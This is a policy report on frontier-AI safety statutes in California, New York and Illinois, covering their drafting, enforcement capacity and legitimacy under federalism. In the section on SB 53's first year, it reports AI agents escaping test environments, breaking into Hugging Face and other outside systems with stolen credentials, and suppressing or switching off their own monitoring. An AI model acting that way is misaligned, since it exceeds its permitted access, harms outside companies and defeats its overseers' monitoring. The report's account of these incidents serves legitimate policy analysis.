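# State regulation of frontier AI in the United States: competence and legitimacy

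## What have states enacted on frontier AI, and why is their authority disputed?

Three American states have passed safety laws for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (rewriting it the following March) and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills of all kinds and 150 enactments, but only these three statutes impose broad safety duties on the developers of the models themselves. Supporters say states are protecting their residents while Washington fails to act. Critics doubt that a state has the staff and money to supervise such companies, and object that most of the Americans affected have no vote in the state that decides.

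### Models, uses and preemption

The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The three statutes instead define it by a fixed threshold. They apply the term to any "foundation model" (trained on broad data, general in its output, and adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

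Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But it is also crude, because smaller models trained more efficiently can reach worrying capabilities while staying below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, raised this problem in its review of state bills. In response, California has its Department of Technology recommend each year whether the legislature should change the definitions.

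All three laws consist mainly of model-level rules, which govern how a company builds, tests or releases a model, whatever anyone later does with it. Use-level rules govern particular uses, such as hiring or insurance. Colorado took this approach in a 2024 law that requires many businesses to check their AI tools for bias. Ball and Rozenshtein, a policy researcher and a law professor, use this distinction throughout *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare. They count most liability for developers as model-level regulation, and they concede that the line between the two levels is blurry. According to another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), advocates of use-level rules want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of model-level rules would rather put the compliance work on a few developers than on the many businesses that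 use their products.

The difference matters for state power. A state can regulate how insurers within its borders use AI without affecting insurers elsewhere. But a frontier developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a state rule about training also affects customers in every other state.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Critics want Congress to preempt California's statute, which expressly yields to any federal law that does so. The statute itself overrides local ordinances adopted from 2025 on about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois likewise reserves the subject to the state.

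### SB 1047 and the veto

The argument over state authority grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The early text, which Ball and Rozenshtein analyzed that June, required developers to "provide reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty event involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within the Department of Technology, and made developers liable for some of what their users did.

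Much of the difficulty was in deciding what "cause" meant. Ball and Rozenshtein imagined an attacker who knows only Russian and has ChatGPT draft the English phishing email that gets him into a power plant in the United States. Under the bill, whether OpenAI had caused the damage would depend on whether the harm would have been "significantly more difficult" to bring about without the model. But an attacker may leave no record of what he typed, and a jury would then have to guess. They contrasted this with cars, where everyone can tell failed brakes from a driver looking at a phone. Nobody had yet worked out a reasonable safety standard for general-purpose AI, so a court would have little to judge a developer by.

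The Assembly removed much of this in August 2024. Its amendments replaced the Frontier Model Division with a board in another agency, replaced the sworn assurance with a duty to take "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. The amended bill would still have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to have outside auditors check their compliance.

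Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on September 29, 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether systems operated in high-risk environments. But he wrote in the veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on evidence.

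Newsom convened a working group of experts to supply the evidence. Its June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill and offered principles under the motto "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he expanded it into a disclosure bill for the largest companies, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the working group's recommendations for the new provisions. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and said it balanced protecting the public with letting the industry grow.

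SB 53, which Newsom signed, still has the defect he named in 2024. It selects models by computing power, and its duties do not depend on whether anyone deploys the model in a high-risk setting. But while SB 1047 would have made developers answerable for the safety of their models, SB 53 requires them to disclose how they manage the risk and then do what they said. That lighter burden probably explains why Newsom signed it better than any change in the thresholds does. The Carnegie Endowment noticed the same shift from liability to transparency in New York and Michigan bills of the period, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, was more critical, writing that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

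### Three statutes from one template

SB 53 centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

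AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mainly requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The state prescribes the topics but lets the company set the standards. The company must then follow its framework and may face a penalty if it doesn't. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

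New York ended up with a law similar to California's. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely, the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced much of the original text with California's. The final act has lower fines than the original proposal and no whistleblower protections or outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services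 that can write further rules, and charges large developers for the office's costs.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It restores the outside audit that New York had dropped after negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with no financial ties to it every year, give the auditor the relevant unredacted material, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines the company's internal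 controls and checks whether it has met its publication duties and followed its framework, but largely does not assess whether the framework is any good.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities exempt | Same thresholds as California |
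| What they must publish | Safety framework (large developers); a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
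| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for missing or false company filings | Attorney general; the emergency agency for missing or false company filings |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

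In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main civil penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The sums are modest, since $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

The three statutes define a critical safety incident identically, and more narrowly than the name suggests. The definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. An AI model that broke into another company's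 computers without hurting anyone would often not qualify.

Such break-ins occurred in 2026, and Newsom acted again. In September he signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a system for designating independent verifiers of AI safety and a state registry of AI auditors. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The resulting recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement that cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends that the state itself set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and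 deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopted them, California's rules would be stricter in several respects than those in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The case against state authority

Ball and Rozenshtein were criticizing an early version of SB 1047, which would have required sworn assurances and created a new regulator. States have since enacted statutes that demand much less, but the argument still applies because it concerns which level of government should regulate models, however strict the rules are. Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to preempt state rules on the models themselves. They were willing to let states regulate how AI is used, and they did not rule out strict federal rules on models. Their essay gives three grounds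 for preemption.

State authority over frontier AI is disputed on three grounds. The first is that a state government, paying state salaries and lacking access to classified intelligence, may be unable to find the people to oversee some of the most complex technology ever built. The second is that separate state rules for products sold nationwide may create a patchwork that obstructs a coherent national policy. The third, considered the most fundamental, is that no single state should decide how much risk to accept for a country whose people mostly cannot vote there, least of all the state where most of the AI companies are located.

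## Do states have the expertise and resources to oversee frontier developers?

The capacity objection concerns both a state's ability to write a sound law and its ability to enforce it. While a bill is pending, legislators can get much of the knowledge they need from universities, companies and campaign groups, but state agencies then have to enforce the law for years with their own staff. California wrote its law reasonably well on its second attempt, apart from one serious mistake about which incidents companies must report. Its ability to enforce the law is harder to judge because SB 53 gives its agencies so little to do.

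### Writing the law

The researchers best qualified to judge SB 1047 disagreed about it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labeled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom, criticized the bill in Fortune in August 2024. She objected to holding developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee. She also thought that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify and which many university researchers depend on. The final text partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled.

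Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thought lawmakers should regulate what people build with AI models rather than the models themselves. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Motor manufacturers don't have to promise that their motors will never end up in a bomb. LeCun also thought the catastrophic risks that motivated the bill were illusory.

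Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. In a letter that August with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They considered it light-touch because it required no license and left companies to assess their own risks.

A better-staffed legislature could not have settled the researchers' disagreement about how large the danger was and who should pay to guard against it. Congress would have heard the same people contradict each other. Li's point about open models, by contrast, concerned how a particular clause would work in practice. Legislators need advice of that kind, and on the day of the veto Newsom sought more of it by announcing a working group led by Li, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and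 Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* covered only frontier models, not AI's effects on jobs or the environmental effects of data centers. It drew partly on the history of tobacco, where companies had known far more about the danger than they told the public, and concluded that government first needed information that only the developers had. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that employees who report dangers be protected, and that government collect reports of incidents. It also recommended letting outside researchers test models without fear of being sued. It described computing power as useful for setting thresholds, but better combined with other measures.

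SB 53 adopted much of what the group recommended. The statute's findings, in AGORA's copy, credit the group with "sound principles". The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as a blend of the group's recommendations, modified parts of SB 1047 and input from others. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

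But the committee was analyzing the text of July 17, 2025, which followed the working group's advice more closely than the final law does. That version required an outside audit every year from 2030, protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and set fines of up to $10 million. The law Newsom signed requires no outside audits and caps fines at $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside researchers from lawsuits. The legislature largely accepted the working group's advice on disclosure but dropped much of its advice on checking what companies disclose.

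Colorado did worse with a law that regulated how AI is used, the approach that critics of SB 1047 preferred. Its 2024 AI Act required AI developers, and businesses that used AI for important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, to guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May but said he worried about complicated compliance rules and a patchwork of state laws. He also pointed out that the act regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, which anti-discrimination law generally does not do. He asked legislators to fix it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. A court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature replaced the act in May, before it had taken effect.

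Ball and Rozenshtein would let states make rules on how people use AI, so Colorado's failure doesn't support the line they draw. If anything, it suggests that laws on AI use are harder to write than laws on developers. Colorado had to devise duties that would suit a bank, a landlord and a hospital, whereas SB 53 applies to a few companies that already had safety policies and employed people to maintain them.

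### Staff and money

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could hire the specialists needed for the Frontier Model Division, the regulator proposed in the early text of SB 1047. The state's budget deficit at the time, which they put at $60 billion, added to their doubt. They also argued that state legislators could not see the classified intelligence they would need to weigh safety against America's position in a geopolitical contest. They thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had more technical AI expertise than any other government body.

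The deficit turned out not to matter much, because SB 53 costs the state very little. In August 2025 California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that it would need about $2 million a year and eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. The department told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that it could not implement the bill without new funding.

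That estimate was also based on the July text of the bill, which gave the attorney general much more to do. The office would have collected and reviewed incident reports, published a yearly summary of them, received audit summaries and been able to update the definition of a large developer. Later amendments moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and removed the audits. The governor's 2026-27 budget still proposed eight posts for the Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. It also proposed two posts for the Office of Emergency Services, at $618,000 a year. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which reports these figures, noted that the late amendments had kept the emergency office's costs out of the earlier analysis.

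In total, the budget proposed ten posts and about $2.8 million, roughly 0.005% of the deficit that worried Ball and Rozenshtein. The money would start in July 2026, six months after the law took effect.

Ten posts may be enough to receive reports and bring an occasional case, but they are far too few to test models. The two posts at the emergency office are for setting up channels for companies and the public to report incidents and for companies to file confidential risk summaries. Someone still has to read the submissions and recognize the rare report that matters.

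The emergency office has a mixed record with technology. Since 2019 it has spent $456.6 million on a new 911 system that it once expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. By March 2026, none of the state's roughly 450 dispatch centers had moved all of its calls to the new system. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office said the project lacked close oversight. Replacing a phone network is a different job from reading safety reports, but the project's history gives little confidence that the office would notice a problem early.

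New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of its new AI office, so a bad state budget year need not shrink it. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision and has enforced cybersecurity rules against them since 2017. It is unclear whether the department can hire people who understand frontier models, and there is no record to judge by because the law takes effect only in January 2027.

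The federal government's own AI testers also work on a small budget. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, which is several times what California proposed for SB 53 but far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The main federal pay scale capped most salaries at about $195,000 in 2025, far below what frontier developers pay experienced researchers.

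CAISI's advantage is its access to companies' models and to federal security agencies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. That November it formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency, among others. Some of these agencies know enough to check a company's claim that its model gives no useful help with a nuclear weapon. California can't check such a claim, even though some state officials hold federal clearances for counterterrorism work. But the testing agreements were voluntary and CAISI had no power to fine anyone, whereas California can require companies to disclose information and penalize them if they don't.

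Salaries seem to matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 led by Scott Singer, lists where its contributors have moved since working on it. Michael Chen went from Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state can recruit at least some specialists. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and had doubted that California could hire the necessary people, is now at OpenAI.

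### The first year of SB 53

The first major test of state oversight came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI itself announced the incident on July 21. Other developers, including Anthropic, disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems.

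SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, which the state said fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It is fairly clear that the break-in fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt, no catastrophe followed, and an AI can break out of a test environment and into another company's servers without deceiving its developer.

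This drafting failure hardly shows a lack of expertise, because Wiener had already written a broader definition. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted without a user's request or safety controls failed badly, even if nobody was hurt. That wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

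In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including break-ins like these (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By then, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

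Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta used existing laws against OpenAI. His office opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed the company by October 2, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued, arguing that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive. Neither argument depends on SB 53. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them, which could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

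The suit shows that California can act against a frontier developer within four months of an incident. Its Department of Justice has more than 6,000 posts and is used to large opponents. It has filed over 50 lawsuits against the current federal administration. But the case also shows how much the state relies on companies to tell it what happened. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). Even if he is right, the state could have foreseen it only if OpenAI had mentioned the danger in its published framework or its confidential summaries.

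California has not yet published the number of incident reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, but these will contain only anonymized, aggregate figures. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a low number means that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies are not reporting.

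Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about SB 53 than this record might suggest. They see it as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for anyone to write detailed rules with confidence. But they want California to improve its arrangements for testing and assessing models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They think much will depend on the state's early choices, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort incoming incident reports.

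### What disclosure and audits leave to the state

Enforcing a law like SB 53 takes less expertise than enforcing a safety standard. For a safety standard, officials would need to know how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and how to measure it. Under SB 53, they compare what a company promised in its framework with what it did, which is routine work for lawyers. Employees who report violations can supply facts that no state inspector would find. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that is usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

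The weakness is that companies write the promises. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by writing a vague framework, which is hard to break. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them in that case. To settle such a dispute, the attorney general has to interpret a technical document that the company wrote, and may well need an expert's help.

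Outside audits move some of this work to specialists whom the developer pays. Illinois will require these audits from 2028, although a weak framework can still pass one. California's new audit laws don't require developers to have an audit. SB 813 lets companies choose whether to use a state-approved verifier, and AB 1405's registry of auditors won't open until 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

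Auditors also have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports the remark alongside recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November. One is that the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or technical skill. Another is that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies pick their own. Either change would make audits more trustworthy, but the state would then need people who can judge the quality of an audit.

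The other November recommendations would demand even more of the state. If it sets its own baseline standards, its officials will have to do more than check whether companies keep their own commitments. If it can order an emergency shutdown, officials may have to decide within hours whether to switch off a model that millions of people are using, when only the developer may fully understand what went wrong. The four experts who advised on the report include Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. The state can evidently get good advice for a few weeks, but keeping such people on call for an emergency is harder. The doubts Ball and Rozenshtein raised in 2024 apply more strongly to these recommendations than to SB 53.

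On December 1, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws he thinks could pass within months (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. An order can start the administrative work, but the legislature must fund new posts, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably have to request the money.

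## Is it legitimate for one state to set rules that reach people elsewhere?

A state that hired every specialist it needed would still be making rules for people who cannot vote its legislators out. About one in nine Americans lives in California. The rest use the same AI models, so they also lose something when a California rule delays a model or removes one of its abilities.

### One model for fifty states

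A single training run takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so if one state requires a change, customers in every state get the changed model. Such a change usually gives up some benefit to reduce some risk, and people disagree about how much to give up. Ball and Rozenshtein think Californians may weigh that tradeoff differently from the rest of the country. They object to a state legislature settling the matter, but they don't claim that people who fear a catastrophe are wrong.

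Kevin Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued to a House subcommittee that states are equal under the Constitution, whatever the size of their economies. Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding, yet it had no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. If California can use its huge market to decide what Ohioans may buy, he argued, Ohioans are living under rules to which they never consented. Developers can't avoid those rules by training a separate model for each state, because they can't afford fifty training runs. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier noted that a farmer can build new pig pens to suit Californians, but training two frontier models, one for them and one for everyone else, would cost about a billion dollars.

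This somewhat overstates the problem. Developers add many safeguards after the main training, by fine-tuning the model or filtering its inputs and outputs, and they could vary some of these from state to state. But a rule about which abilities a model may have, or when a company may first release it, would in practice reach everyone.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, so a customer in Ohio gets the same model as before and can also read about its risks. Writing these documents costs very little compared with training a model. Frazier himself would let states "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts", though he seems to have had uses of AI in mind. Disclosure can still affect the model indirectly, because a company that must follow its published framework might delay a release to avoid breaking it. But the company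 wrote the framework and can revise it, so California is not imposing its own view of acceptable risk.

The objection applies much more strongly to the recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November 2026. A minimum safety standard set by California would govern the model that everyone uses, and an emergency shutdown order could cut off users in all fifty states.

People usually fear that a large state will indulge its preferences at other people's expense. California imports most of its pork, so when its voters banned the sale of meat from cruelly confined pigs in 2018, most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Much of the cost of regulating frontier AI, however, would fall on California's own companies. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state. That gives its politicians a strong reason not to regulate too harshly,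 but it may also tempt them to regulate too little, which would expose people elsewhere to risks they had no vote on.

### The states' reply and the silence of Congress

State Senator Scott Wiener defended California's authority in a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose Democrat, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) argues that the bill's duties apply to developers because they do business in California, wherever they are based. A company that sells to Californians can expect to follow rules that protect them. Wiener added that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, and that California had already acted on data privacy, social media and net neutrality.

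Wiener's first point is sound for the company, but it is a weaker answer to the Ohioan, who didn't choose to do business in California. A large developer also can't easily leave the world's fifth-largest economy, and a developer that publishes an open model has no practical way to keep it out of one state.

His second point matters more. Without a law, the developer's unelected executives decide how much risk everybody takes. Ohioans would gain little self-government if California withdrew its rules and nobody replaced them. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, made a similar argument in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. He agreed that a patchwork would be a poor long-term outcome, and said state lawmakers had worked together to keep their bills similar. But if Congress isn't solving the problem, he said, "obviously the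 states should step up". In May 2025 California legislators of both parties wrote a letter defending their authority against a proposed ten-year moratorium, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

Eight of California's Democrats in Congress disagreed with Wiener and asked Newsom on August 15, 2024, to veto SB 1047. The parts of their letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) concern the immaturity of safety science and the danger to California's economy. Four days later, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and car-emissions rules from federal preemption, but that states should defer to Congress on the subjects covered by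 SB 1047. They argued that AI has an international reach and that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries.

Ball and Rozenshtein also doubted that a state rule would work. If California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians would download it from there. This seems to conflict with their complaint that California's rules would reach the whole country, but both can be true because a law that binds every company with Californian customers may still fail to stop an anonymous programmer in Nevada.

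On the day of the veto, Lofgren said the issue "should be handled at the federal level" and that Congress and the administration were moving on AI governance, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). More than two years later, Congress has not passed a comparable law. California House members have since opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues Opposing AI Moratorium Reconciliation Bill*. These positions are consistent, because a member can want states to defer to a federal law and still object to blocking state laws when there is no federal one.

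Ball and Rozenshtein suggested in 2024 that Congress might have chosen not to pass safety rules for AI models. A bipartisan Senate group had spent months hearing from experts, including about the risk of extinction, and its roadmap then prioritized $32 billion of research spending and the enforcement of existing laws. Neither presidential candidate was campaigning for such rules. On this reading, the country had considered regulation and decided against it, and California was overruling that decision.

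The evidence for this was thin even then. The roadmap asked Senate committees to work out when developers should have to test models before release, which looks more like postponing regulation than refusing it. Congress could also have preempted state rules if it wanted none. In 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have covered almost every kind of AI rule, so the vote doesn't show that senators approved of state frontier laws, but it is hard to read as a settled wish to keep states out.

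State action may help keep Congress from legislating. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) describes a 2022 federal privacy bill that Californians in Congress, including then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, resisted because they feared it would protect their constituents less than state law did. Some analysts thought the federal bill was stronger overall. Partly because of that resistance, Congress ran out of time to pass it, and people in other states went without the protections it would have given them.

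In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier argues that the limits on a state's power outside its borders do not loosen when Congress fails to act, whatever the reason, and he accuses state legislators of a "savior complex". He cites a RAISE Act sponsor who said the bill would keep people safe in the city, the state, the country and the world, and takes this as an admission that New York meant to regulate beyond its borders. But almost anything that protects New Yorkers from an engineered pandemic protects everyone else too. Frazier is right that Congress's silence gives a state no additional power, but a state doesn't need any to protect its own residents. The silence therefore matters mainly to the political question of whether a state should use the power it has.

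### The California effect

Companies sometimes follow a large state's rule everywhere because running two systems would cost more. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car-emissions standards. Frontier models are an extreme case because a developer has one main product and can hardly make a separate version for California. Defenders of state laws see this wider reach as an advantage. Brookings argued that California's rules could also protect people outside the state, and needed only to be better than having no federal law. Ball and Rozenshtein answered that a standard can spread nationwide without being good for the country.

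California's car emissions rules are a poor precedent for a state acting alone, because Congress authorized them. In 1967 it barred states from setting emissions standards for new cars but let California, which had already begun to regulate its smog, apply for exemptions. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. A driver in Ohio who disliked this arrangement had representatives in Congress who could change it. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions from Congress that canceled three of the exemptions, and California sued.

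Congress has not given California a similar role in AI. SB 53's approach does have some democratic backing outside California, because elected legislators in New York and Illinois passed laws much like it. But the three states have about a fifth of the country's population, so roughly four in five Americans cannot vote for the legislators who set these rules.

### What the courts allow

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause: states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. A state law that openly favors local companies will usually fail. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts uphold a law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike unless its burden on interstate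 commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs. The producers argued that a state may not in effect control business outside its borders, even if its law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), all nine justices rejected that as a general rule, partly because so many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere. If they had accepted it, SB 53 would be at serious risk of being struck down.

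The justices agreed on little else. Five voted to uphold the ban, but for different reasons. Three of them thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and the other two thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four in the minority would have sent the case back to a lower court to apply the *Pike* test. Six justices wanted to keep that test in some form. The Court left open what happens when two states impose conflicting duties, and how much weight judges should give to effects outside the state.

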